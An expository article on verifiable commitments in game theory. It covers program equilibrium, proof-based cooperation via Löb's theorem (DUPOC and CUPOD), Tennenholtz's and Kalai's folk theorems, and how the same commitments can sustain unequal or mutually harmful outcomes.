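# Threats and punishment under verifiable commitments, and their effect on cooperation

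## Commitments, threats and the hope placed in verification

In game theory, a *commitment* is a choice of how to act that a party makes before play begins and cannot change afterwards. It is *verifiable* if the other party can check, before acting, what the commitment is and that it is binding. Contracts, deposits and agents with fixed instructions all give people some ability to make verifiable commitments. Software could give them more, since two programs that can read each other's code can each check what the other will do. Computer scientists study the stable outcomes of such encounters under the name *program equilibrium*. Researchers study when this ability lets self-interested parties cooperate, and when it lets them threaten and punish one another.

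### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

A *game* describes a situation in which what each player gets depends on the others' actions as well as their own. It lists the players, the actions open to each of them, and a *payoff* for each player under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the result, taking into account everything the player cares about. A table can show a game with two players, called Row and Column. Row picks a row, Column picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives Row's payoff first and Column's second. In the game below, each player picks once, without seeing the other's pick.

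| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a failure to cooperate. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defection therefore *dominates* cooperation for Row, meaning that it is better whatever Column does. Column's position is the same, so both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

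Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, which is a combination of actions from which no player gains by switching alone. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the game theorist Roger Myerson (2009) gives the usual reason for predicting equilibria. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would want to do something else, and the prediction would be wrong. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it may not be good for the players. Economists judge that by looking for a *Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. An outcome that allows no such change is *efficient*. Mutual defection is the only inefficient outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma, since going from 0, 0 to 2, 2 is a Pareto improvement. The other three outcomes are efficient, even the lopsided ones, because any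 move away from 3, −1 leaves the lone defector worse off.

The *minimax payoff* is the most a player can secure when the others act to minimize that player's payoff. To keep Row's payoff as low as possible, Column would defect, which limits Row to 0, because cooperating would let Row get 3. Row's minimax payoff is therefore 0, and so is Column's. An outcome is *individually rational* for a player if it gives that player at least their minimax payoff. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are individually rational for both players. When only one player cooperates, the outcome is not individually rational for that player, who gets −1 and could have had at least 0 by defecting.

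Some bad equilibria persist only because of what the players expect of each other. In an example from Myerson, two people can each be friendly or aggressive. They get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that person gets 40 and the other gets 0. Both being friendly and both being aggressive are equilibria, so a pair stuck at 20 each needs only a new shared expectation, which a leader they both accept might supply. Announcements do not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who fully believes that the other will cooperate still gains 1 by defecting. Talk that does not change any payoffs is called *cheap talk*, and the players need something that binds them to do better than 0, 0.

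### Why giving up options can help

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas C. Schelling (1956) worked out how binding oneself can be an advantage. In ordinary bargaining, if a party can still give way, its opponent knows it, so the party's freedom may be what Schelling called "freedom to capitulate". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory.

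His example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I will not go higher" achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse it. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house, and a seller who prefers the money will take it. An agent has the same advantage if his board has authorised only $16,000 and cannot meet again for months.

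*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes commitment in general terms as a player visibly and irreversibly lowering some of his own payoffs in the table. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can benefit the player. Suppose Row posts a bond and loses 2 if it defects while Column cooperates. Row's payoff in that cell falls from 3 to 1, and no other payoff changes. Row now does best to answer cooperation with cooperation (2 against 1) and defection with defection (0 against −1). If Column moves first and Row sees the move, Column gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. Row then gets 2 instead of the 0 it would get without the bond. Any forfeit above 1 would have the same effect.

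If both players move at once, however, Row's bond alone achieves nothing, because defection is still Column's dominant strategy. Schelling concluded that both parties must then be able to make enforceable promises. If both post the bond, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one. The players then face a problem of the friendly-or-aggressive kind, and which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects of the other.

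### Unconditional and conditional commitments

An *unconditional* commitment fixes one action whatever the other party does. It does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Column defects whichever action Row commits to, and gets 3 if Row has committed to cooperate. A *conditional* commitment makes one's action depend on what the other party has committed to. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives examples of both from shops. A price printed in a newspaper is unconditional, while an offer to match any competitor's printed price is conditional.

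Their main illustration is a divorce with the incentives of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse may hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's type. A tough lawyer is aggressive towards everyone. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anybody else, including a spouse without a lawyer. On the payoffs above, two flexible lawyers earn their clients 2 each. If one spouse keeps a flexible lawyer, the other gets 0 by switching to a tough lawyer or by appearing alone and fighting, and −1 by appearing alone and cooperating. A flexible lawyer also does as well as any alternative against every other choice the opposing spouse could make, so neither spouse has a reason to hire differently. The spouses therefore cooperate in a single encounter, even though they have no future dealings to protect.

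Loosely worded conditional commitments can fail to determine what people will do. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives the example of two people planning a holiday. If one will go exactly when the other goes, and the other will go exactly when the first stays at home, no pair of actions satisfies both conditions. If each will go exactly when the other does, they could either both go or both stay. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each commitment depend on the other side's chosen commitment, which is already settled, rather than on the resulting action.

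### Promises and threats

Schelling describes a *promise* as a commitment made to the other party, which a bargain needs whenever somebody will later have an incentive to cheat. His example is the corporation's legal "right" to be sued. Nobody wants a lawsuit, but a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract.

A *threat* is a commitment to harm the other party, and usually oneself, unless a demand is met. The harm to oneself distinguishes it from what Schelling calls a warning. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway. A driver who vows to ram any car that does not yield is making a threat, since he would much prefer not to carry it out. He never has an incentive to ram anyone, but he may have an incentive to bind himself to do so, because if the threat works, he won't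 have to carry it out.

Threats and promises often come together. In the following game from Schelling's book (with new labels for the actions), Column moves first and Row sees the move.

| | Column picks Left | Column picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks Up** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Row picks Down** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Without commitments, Column picks Left and Row's best answer is Up, so Row gets 2 and Column gets 5. Column avoids Right because Row would answer with Down, leaving Column with 0. If Row only threatens to answer Left with Down, Column still picks Left, because Left gives Column 1 and Right gives 0. Row must also promise to answer Right with Up. Column then picks Right, which gives 4 rather than 1, and Row gets 4 too. The promise helps Column once the threat is in place, but the two commitments together leave Column 1 worse off and Row 2 better off than if Row could not commit.

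By this standard, the pledge that makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, "I will cooperate if and only if you do", contains very little threat. A player would defect against a defector anyway, so that half of the pledge is a warning. Only the promise to cooperate with a cooperator needs to be binding, because keeping it means accepting a payoff of 2 when defecting would give 3.

### Why the other side has to see it

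A commitment works by changing the other party's expectations, so it cannot influence a party that cannot see it. In the house buyer's case, a seller who does not know about the bet may hold out for $18,000. The buyer would gladly have paid that before making the bet but now has to refuse, so he has given up his flexibility for no gain. Telling the seller about the bet is not enough, because a buyer who had made no bet would say the same. Schelling stressed that the committed party must convey evidence, and that some channels cannot carry it. For example, someone can post a signed cheque but cannot show over the telephone that the signature is real.

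Commitment can lose its value when the evidence for it is even slightly unreliable. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied a leader who moves first and a follower who observes the move with a little error. The leader's advantage vanished, however small the error. A follower who is already sure what the leader will do attributes any surprising observation to noise, so the leader cannot influence the follower by moving differently. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that this result depends on considering only equilibria in which nobody randomises. If players may randomise, the same game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, provided the noise is small. Commitment can therefore keep its value under slight noise, but whether it does depends on which equilibrium the players expect.

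### The hope

If promises fail because nobody can check them or because nothing binds the person who makes them, the obvious remedy seems to be to make them verifiable and binding. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for machines that cooperate with people and with one another, cites the political scientists Fearon and Powell for the view that rational parties fail to cooperate only because of an information problem or a commitment problem. In an information problem, someone knows too little or believes something false. In a commitment problem, someone cannot make a credible promise or threat. Some scholars add a third cause, a prize that nobody can divide, but even then the parties could bind themselves to a lottery instead of fighting. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a pure commitment problem, because both players already know everything about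 the game. Better communication would not help them, but one credible conditional commitment would solve it.

The strongest form of the hope is that parties will cooperate if they know each other's options and payoffs and can each make binding commitments that the other can inspect before acting. These conditions would remove both causes of failure. Cooperation would need no goodwill or long relationship, and the parties would reach 2, 2 for the same selfish reasons that now take them to 0, 0. Kalai and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that a rich enough set of voluntary commitment devices resolves all conflicts of the Prisoner's Dilemma type. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) adds that players in one-shot games already need a degree of mutual transparency to form the matching expectations that lead to a Nash equilibrium. They could use that transparency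 to reveal commitments and do better than the equilibrium.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also distinguishes information problems from commitment problems. The hope placed in verification matters in practice when software agents deal with each other. An operator can start and stop such agents at will, so they may have no lasting reputation to lose. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) concludes that their promises are only cheap talk, and develops contracts that agents built on language models can negotiate and carry out themselves.

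The secret ballot works by preventing verification. A voter who cannot prove how he voted cannot sell his vote, because no buyer could check that he delivered it. For the same reason, as Schelling observed, nobody can usefully threaten him over it. A system that let voters prove their choice would make both bribery and intimidation possible. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that commitment serves threats as well as promises, but they conjecture that broad gains in the skills of cooperation still do more good than harm, partly because gains in coercive power tend to cancel out when everyone has them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a less reassuring finding in its review of earlier work, that agents able to simulate each other can end up worse off because simulation makes new threats possible. Since verification makes both promises and threats believable,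 it remains an open question which of the two will shape what parties do when they can check each other's binding commitments.

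## How readable commitments produce cooperation

Computer programs give an exact meaning to a commitment that depends on the other side's commitment, which can otherwise sound circular because each side seems to have to wait for the other. They can do this because a program is both a set of instructions and a text that another program can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, traced this double role to the mathematician John von Neumann and used it to define a game that programs play on people's behalf.

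### Program games

A *program game* starts from an ordinary game, the *base game*, and adds a stage before it:

1. Each player writes a program and submits it, without having seen the other's.
2. A computer runs both programs and gives each one the text of the other as input.
3. Each program returns an action, and the players get the payoffs that the base game assigns to those two actions.

Each player's only choice is which program to submit, so a program game is an ordinary game whose actions are programs. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a set of programs from which no player can gain by being the only one to switch. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) and other recent work also use the name "open-source game" for a program game. A submitted program is a verifiable commitment because its author can no longer change it and the other program can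 inspect it before acting.

In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each does best by keeping their own disk closed while the other's is open, so the base game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Every program has to return an answer eventually, so two programs can't each predict the other by simply running it. The first would run the second, which would run the first, and neither would finish. Tennenholtz avoided this by using a programming language without loops, in which every program must stop.

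### Cooperating with an identical program

In such a language, Tennenholtz wrote a program that compares the two submitted texts. If they are identical, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects.

Two copies of this program form an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Row switches to any other program, Column's program finds a difference and defects. Row then gets −1 if its new program cooperates and 0 if it defects, both less than 2. The same is true for Column, so neither player gains by switching.

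The result is older than the term "program equilibrium". In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard (1988) imagined a tournament in which programs read each other's code, and entered a program named MIRROR that cooperates only with copies of itself. In his example, five MIRRORs and five programs that always defect each play the other nine once, with mutual defection paying 1 and mutual cooperation paying 2. The defectors score 9 each, while the MIRRORs score 13, because each earns 2 from the other four MIRRORs and 1 from each defector. As the paper was going to press, Howard added a note crediting R. P. McAfee, who had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article.

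Howard also had to show that a program can recognise a copy of itself. A program that contained its own complete text would seem to need a copy inside the copy, and so on forever. Howard's program instead consists of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. These instructions check that the other program's text begins with the quoted passage and then repeats it in quotation marks. Because the program checks both halves against the same quoted passage, it needs no further copy.

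### The punishment behind the cooperation

This equilibrium depends on the instruction to defect against any other program, which commits Column to punishing every departure by Row. Without it, Column would be committed to cooperating unconditionally, and Row would gain by defecting. Column must even punish harmless departures, such as a program that would have cooperated but has different text.

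In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the punisher loses nothing by carrying out this punishment, because defection is the dominant action. In Schelling's terms, the punishment is therefore closer to a warning than to a threat.

In other games, the action that hurts a deviator most may also hurt the punisher, but a program can still bind its author to that action. Tennenholtz used such punishments to prove a version of the commitment folk theorem, in which mutual cooperation is only one of many outcomes that programs can support.

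Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, readable programs make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as it does when both players post a bond, because a program that always defects does so whatever the other player submits.

### Why identical text is a fragile test

To cooperate through Tennenholtz's program, two people must submit exactly the same text. Howard pointed out that somebody could copy his program, insert a few extra spaces and adjust the quoted part to match. The new program would cooperate with its own copies but not with the original. A population could then split into many almost identical types that cooperate only among themselves. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, adds that the match also fails if one program contains an extra comment, or if one is written in C++ and the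 other in Python. In each case two people who wanted to cooperate get 0 instead of 2.

Howard suggested comparing only the part of each program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs that differ elsewhere could then cooperate, but the compared parts would still have to match letter for letter. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2019) judged that players are unlikely to reach Tennenholtz's equilibrium in practice and proposed a program that simulates its opponent instead of comparing code.

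### Proving what the other program will do

Another remedy is to examine what the other program will do, regardless of how it is written. A *formal proof* is a text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a computer can check it. A program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so one program can look for proofs about what another will return.

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell study two programs of this type. Each checks every possible text of up to *k* characters to see whether it is the required proof.

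- **DUPOC** ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects.
- **CUPOD** ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") defects if it finds a proof that the other program will defect against it. Otherwise it cooperates.

The limit on proof length can decide the outcome. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD with a limit of ten characters cooperates and gets −1, because a proof that its opponent defects can't be written in ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

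Critch, Dennis and Russell assume that the proof system is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true. DUPOC therefore never cooperates with a program that defects against it, since it would first have to prove something false. For the same reason, CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates with it. This makes CUPOD seem more cooperative than DUPOC, so one might expect two CUPODs to be more likely to cooperate with each other than two DUPOCs.

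### How Löb's theorem settles the circle

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate if their budget is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will. Such a proof would seem to need a proof that the other copy finds a proof, and so on without end. No finite proof could contain all of this, so it seems that both searches should fail and both programs should defect. When Critch, Dennis and Russell asked about a hundred computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, around 95% wrongly answered that both would defect.

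The reason is *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can prove the sentence "if P has a proof, then P is true", then by this theorem it can also prove P itself. A sound system therefore can't prove that sentence for every P, because it would then prove every statement, including the false ones. The logician Raymond Smullyan illustrated the theorem with a cure that works if the patient believes in it. A patient who knows this and reasons like a proof system will come to believe in the cure and recover.

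Cooperation between two DUPOCs is self-fulfilling in the same way, because their code turns a proof of cooperation into cooperation. Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, so Critch proved a version for programs with a limited budget. Applied to two DUPOCs, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a proof that both DUPOCs cooperate fits within their budget, each of them finds it and cooperates. Anyone can confirm this from the code, and the proof system can prove it.
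2. Consider the sentence "If this sentence has a short proof, both DUPOCs cooperate", and call it S. A sentence can refer to itself in this way through a device much like Howard's quotation.
3. Suppose that S has a short proof. A slightly longer text could then contain that proof, followed by a check that the proof exists. Together these prove that both DUPOCs cooperate. The longer text still fits within the budget, so by step 1 they do cooperate.
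4. Step 3 has established that if S has a short proof, both DUPOCs cooperate. This is exactly what S states, so S is true and the reasoning so far is a proof of it.
5. This proof of S is itself short if the budget is large. Its length grows only with the number of digits needed to write the budget down. By step 3, then, both DUPOCs cooperate.

The proof avoids the endless chain because it uses one sentence about itself in place of a new proof for every layer.

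The same argument makes two CUPODs defect. A CUPOD defects if it finds a proof that the other will defect, so finding a proof that both defect would make both of them defect. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and with a large budget both programs find it. Although CUPOD seems kinder than DUPOC, two CUPODs get 0 each, while two DUPOCs get 2 each. A proof of defection can't make itself true in this way between two DUPOCs, because nothing in DUPOC's code makes it defect in response to such a proof.

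When budgets are too small for any useful proof, every program takes its default action, so both results reverse. Two CUPODs then cooperate, but they start defecting once their budgets are large enough to prove what the other will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell conclude that human institutions about to reveal their inner workings should consider moving from CUPOD-like to DUPOC-like policies first. They imagine two organisations that inspect each other and then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would not be a contract, and nobody could enforce it. But if each organisation's policy is to cooperate once it has good evidence that the other will, a statement that both can check would lead both to cooperate.

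### What the proof-based test gains and costs

Two DUPOCs with large budgets also form a program equilibrium. If Row switches to another program, Column's DUPOC cooperates only if it proves that the new program cooperates too, in which case Row gets 2. Otherwise Column's DUPOC defects, and Row gets at most 0. Row therefore cannot improve on the 2 it already gets. As with Tennenholtz's program, the prospect of defection deters players from switching, but DUPOC can cooperate with a program whose text differs from its own.

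Critch, who studied DUPOC under the earlier name FairBot, proved that two programs can cooperate even if they are written quite differently. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and its budget for finding one must grow with the length of the other program's code. Any two such programs cooperate once their budgets are large enough. The argument also holds with some randomness. If each program looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least 0.95, and cooperates with probability 0.95 when it finds one, then both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

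Conditional promises can also produce cooperation. Critch, Dennis and Russell describe CIMCIC, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though each makes its cooperation depend on the other's. CIMCIC also cooperates with DUPOC.

DUPOC cooperates only if the other program is legible as well as cooperative. If the other program's code is too tangled to analyse within DUPOC's budget, DUPOC defects, even if the other program would have cooperated. Searching for a proof by trying every text in alphabetical order also takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, although programs that try the most promising proofs first could finish far sooner. In 2013, hobbyists held a tournament for programs that could read each other's code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026),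 analysing an opponent was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored its code. The theorems establish what such programs can do with enough computing power, but the tournament suggests that people may find them hard to write well.

### When a strict program meets a lenient one

Critch, Dennis and Russell could not determine what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. They conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but the argument they considered for this has a flaw. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, which suggests that the two must take opposite actions. DUPOC would then have to be the defector, since it never cooperates with one. But the swap leaves the proof system unchanged, and statements about one action might be easier to prove in that system than statements about the other.

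*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) repaired the argument by specifying a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Its axioms identify the actions with the numbers 0 and 1 but don't specify which action is which number. Swapping the two actions throughout a valid proof therefore produces another valid proof of the same length.

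When DUPOC and CUPOD meet with equal budgets, DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD will cooperate, and CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC will defect. The swap turns the first statement into the second, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect, and DUPOC would have proved the false statement that CUPOD cooperates. A sound proof system cannot prove a false statement, so both searches fail and each program takes its default action. DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets −1.

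The theorem holds at every budget in this proof system, so giving both programs more computing power does not help CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues verified the theorem in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. CUPOD fails to prove that DUPOC defects, even though it does. DUPOC defects because it finds no proof of up to *k* characters that CUPOD cooperates, and proving that no such proof exists can itself take more than *k* characters. Full readability therefore does not protect a lenient program such as CUPOD, which has DUPOC's entire code but still loses because it cooperates whenever it finds no proof of defection.

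The next table combines this theorem with other outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues proved. Budgets are assumed to be large and equal, and the payoff of the program on the left is listed first.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Always defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **DUPOC** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
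| **CUPOD** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If players could submit only these four programs and could not randomise, there would be two equilibria, one in which both submit DUPOC and one in which both always defect. Neither includes CUPOD. DUPOC does at least as well as CUPOD against all four programs, and better against two of them. Against CUPOD, the worst replies are CUPOD itself and constant defection, while constant cooperation would earn 2 and DUPOC would earn 3.

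A program's description can also be a poor guide to its behaviour. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against every program, although its rule sounds like a precaution against exploitation. Critch, Dennis and Russell had even presented, as an easy exercise, the claim that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. If DIMCID defects, the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the other defects" is automatically true because its first half is false. A proof that DIMCID defects is therefore enough to make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists whatever the other program does.

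Duclaux and colleagues also simulated what happens when successful programs spread. They used the four programs in the table and four more that simulate their opponents, matched them at random, and let those with above-average payoffs become more common. With full readability, every population reached universal cooperation. Only DUPOC survived in some populations, but in most it survived alongside programs that always cooperate and programs that copy what an opponent does to an unconditional cooperator. When they added two programs to the eight, 97.5% of populations still reached universal cooperation.

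The Prisoner's Dilemma favours this result. Because every program in the simulation returned a definite action, mutual cooperation was the only outcome that gave both players more than their minimax payoff of 0. A program could punish others for failing to cooperate, but no other outcome would have given it a higher payoff while still leaving the other player with more than 0.

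## Why the same commitments also support bad outcomes

If programs may randomise, many outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma besides mutual cooperation give both players more than 0. Programs can sustain each of these outcomes in the same way they sustain cooperation, and some of them are very unequal. In other games, the same method sustains outcomes that leave both players worse off than if neither could commit.

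### A lopsided deal in the Prisoner's Dilemma

With the payoffs used so far, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other does. If Row cooperates with probability *x* and Column with probability *y*, Row's expected payoff is 3*y* − *x* and Column's is 3*x* − *y*.

Suppose Row submits a program that defects 60% of the time if Column's program always cooperates with it, and always defects otherwise. Column submits a program that always cooperates with Row's program and defects against any other. Row gets 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 and Column gets 1.2 − 1 = 0.2.

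Column can't get a better deal by switching programs, because Row would then defect and Column would get at most 0. Row can't do better by switching either, because Column's program would respond by defecting. The two programs are therefore in equilibrium, although Row gains 2.6 over mutual defection and Column gains only 0.2.

Row could go a little further and defect two thirds of the time. Column would then get exactly 0 and would have no reason to refuse. In general, programs can support any pair of cooperation rates in which neither player cooperates more than three times as often as the other. Two thirds of all possible pairs meet this condition. In *49*, a podcast episode on program equilibrium (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld gave a similar example and remarked that in some sense "almost everything can happen".

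The lopsided deal is efficient, since any change that gave Column more would leave Row with less. Rules that allowed only efficient outcomes would still allow it.

### Tennenholtz's general theorem

Tennenholtz proved that the same construction works in every finite game. In this theorem, a combination of payoffs is *feasible* if the players can reach it by each independently choosing an action or randomising over actions. Program equilibria can produce exactly the feasible combinations that give every player at least their minimax payoff.

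The proof uses one program, which all the players submit:

1. The program contains a target, which lists how each player should act. It also contains a punishment for each player, which lists how the others can hold that player down to the minimax payoff.
2. When it runs, the program compares its own text with the texts of the other programs. If they all match, it plays its owner's part in the target. If one player's text differs, it plays its owner's part in that player's punishment.
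3. If everybody submits the program, they reach the target. A player who submits anything else meets the punishment and gets at most the minimax payoff. The target gives at least as much, so nobody gains by switching.
4. No equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax payoff. In a two-player game, each player can submit a program that ignores the other's and plays a suitable mixture of actions. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some mixture secures the minimax payoff whatever the other player does, so anybody who was getting less would switch to it.

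Economists call a result of this kind a *folk theorem*. In the original folk theorem, the same players repeat a game, and the prospect of later punishment can support the same wide range of outcomes that commitments can support in a single encounter.

The proof requires only that the target give each player at least their minimax payoff, so the same punishments can sustain a target that is unfair or wasteful. A *punishing equilibrium* is an equilibrium sustained by commitments to punish any departure from it, whether its outcome is good or bad.

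The worst outcome that commitments can support depends on how much the players can harm one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 0, which is also what the players get without commitments, so no program equilibrium leaves anyone worse off. In some other games, the minimax payoff is lower than what the players get without commitments, so a program equilibrium can leave them worse off.

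### Harm that benefits nobody

In the following game, each player can harm the other. Doing so costs the player 1 and costs the victim 5.

| | Column refrains | Column harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Row refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |
| **Row harms** | −1, −5 | −6, −6 |

Without commitments, neither player in this game harms the other, because doing so would only lower their own payoff by 1. Both get 0, the highest payoff in the table. But each player's minimax payoff is −5, because the other player can always choose to harm them.

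Now suppose both players submit a program that harms 80% of the time if the other program is identical, and always harms otherwise. On average, each player loses 0.8 by harming and 4 by being harmed, for an expected payoff of −4.8. If Row switches to any other program, Column's program always harms Row. Row then gets −5 by refraining and −6 by harming. Both are worse than −4.8, so Row keeps the program, and Column does the same.

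The players could do even worse. If each harmed five sixths of the time, both would get −5. Five sixths of all possible pairs of harming rates are equilibrium outcomes, and all of these except the one in which nobody harms are worse for both players than having no commitments.

In one of the stranger equilibria, Row always harms Column and Column never harms Row, so Row gets −1 and Column gets −5. Both would prefer that Row stop, but Column's own commitment helps keep the harm going, because its program harms Row if Row submits any other program. Column gains nothing by withdrawing this program, because Row's program would still harm Column for certain.

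### Why the threat is not empty

Game theorists usually dismiss an equilibrium that depends on a threat nobody would want to carry out. In the harm game, punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and cannot undo the move being punished. If Column could decide after seeing Row refrain, Column would refrain too. Row would know this and ignore the threat.

This objection wrongly assumes that Column can still decide whether to punish after Row departs. Once Column has submitted its program, the program carries out the punishment automatically, and Row can read in advance that it will.

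If Row has submitted this program, Column's single best reply is to submit an identical one, which gives Column −4.8, while every other program gives −5 or less. If Column deleted the costly punishment and kept the rest, its program's text would differ from Row's, so Row's program would harm Column for certain. Column's program would still harm Row 80% of the time, and Column would get −5.8.

Occasional mistakes do not destroy the equilibrium either. Suppose Row submits some other program by accident with probability *e*. Column gets at least −4.8(1 − *e*) − 6*e* by keeping to the original program, and at most −5(1 − *e*) from any other program, since no payoff in the game is above 0. Keeping to the program is therefore better as long as *e* is below about 3%.

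### Sharing by lottery

Tennenholtz's players randomise separately, which limits what they can achieve together. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a game called fight-or-relinquish.

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is the dominant action, and each player's minimax payoff is 2. The players would average 5 each if they tossed one coin to decide who fights and who relinquishes. If they randomise separately, with the same probability as each other, the best they can do is to fight five eighths of the time. This yields only 3.125 each, because both fight in 39% of cases and both relinquish in 14%. They could take turns if they met repeatedly, but not in a single encounter.

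Kalai and colleagues call each commitment a *device*, and they let the players use any lottery over the cells of the table (a *correlated strategy*). In their commitment folk theorem, they prove that for every finite two-player game, a single collection of devices can support every payoff pair that some lottery produces and that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs.

The players can run the lottery themselves. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, two parents must decide who gets custody of a child. Each puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. Under their contract, one parent gets custody if the numbers match and the other gets it if they differ. A parent who picks a number at random makes the chances equal, whatever the other parent writes. This is a *jointly controlled lottery*, because neither side can bias it alone.

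The devices in the proof extend this idea to any lottery. Each has three parts:

- a description of a lottery over outcomes, or a blank if the player does not want to commit
- a number between 0 and 1
- a fallback action

If both devices name the same lottery, they add the two numbers, drop any whole-number part and use the remainder to draw the outcome. If the lotteries differ or either device is blank, both players take their fallback actions.

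In fight-or-relinquish, for example, the players can name a lottery in which Row fights alone if the remainder is below 0.5 and Column fights alone otherwise. If Row's number is 0.7 and Column's is 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the remainder is 0.3. Row fights and gets 10, while Column relinquishes and gets 0. Column would prefer to fight, which would give it 2, but the device has already committed it to relinquishing.

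To prove the theorem, suppose both players name the target lottery, draw their numbers at random, and choose fallback actions that hold the other player to the minimax payoff. Neither player can then gain by changing only their own choices. Picking the number in some other way changes nothing, because adding a random number to any fixed number and dropping the whole part leaves a random remainder. Naming another lottery, or leaving the description blank, triggers the fallback actions and gives the player at most the minimax payoff.

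The devices must also hide each player's fallback action from the other player's device. In a variation of the game, each fighter picks one of two styles. When both fight, a "trend setter" gets 3 if the styles differ and 1 if they match, while a "copier" gets the reverse. The copier has to pick a style at random to hold the trend setter to an average of 2. If the trend setter's device could read this fallback action, it would pick the other style, and the trend setter would get 3. Kalai and colleagues prevent this by letting the devices react only to the lotteries and numbers.

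Their theorem lets players reach the coin toss, with its payoffs of 5, 5, but it also lets them reach the bad outcomes. The exact theorem generally requires infinitely many commitment devices, but Kalai and colleagues also proved a version with finitely many for lotteries whose chances are all multiples of 1/*n*. That version covers both of the bad outcomes above with *n* = 5. The lottery for the lopsided deal has a 40% chance of mutual cooperation and a 60% chance that Row alone defects. The lottery for the harm game has an 80% chance that both players harm and a 20% chance that neither does, for an expected payoff of −4.8 each.

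### What "voluntary" protects

Kalai and colleagues call their devices *voluntary* because each player can still play the original game without committing. For every action there is a neutral device that takes that action, whatever device the other player has chosen. The other player's device responds the same way to every neutral device, so its response cannot depend on what an uncommitted player plans to do.

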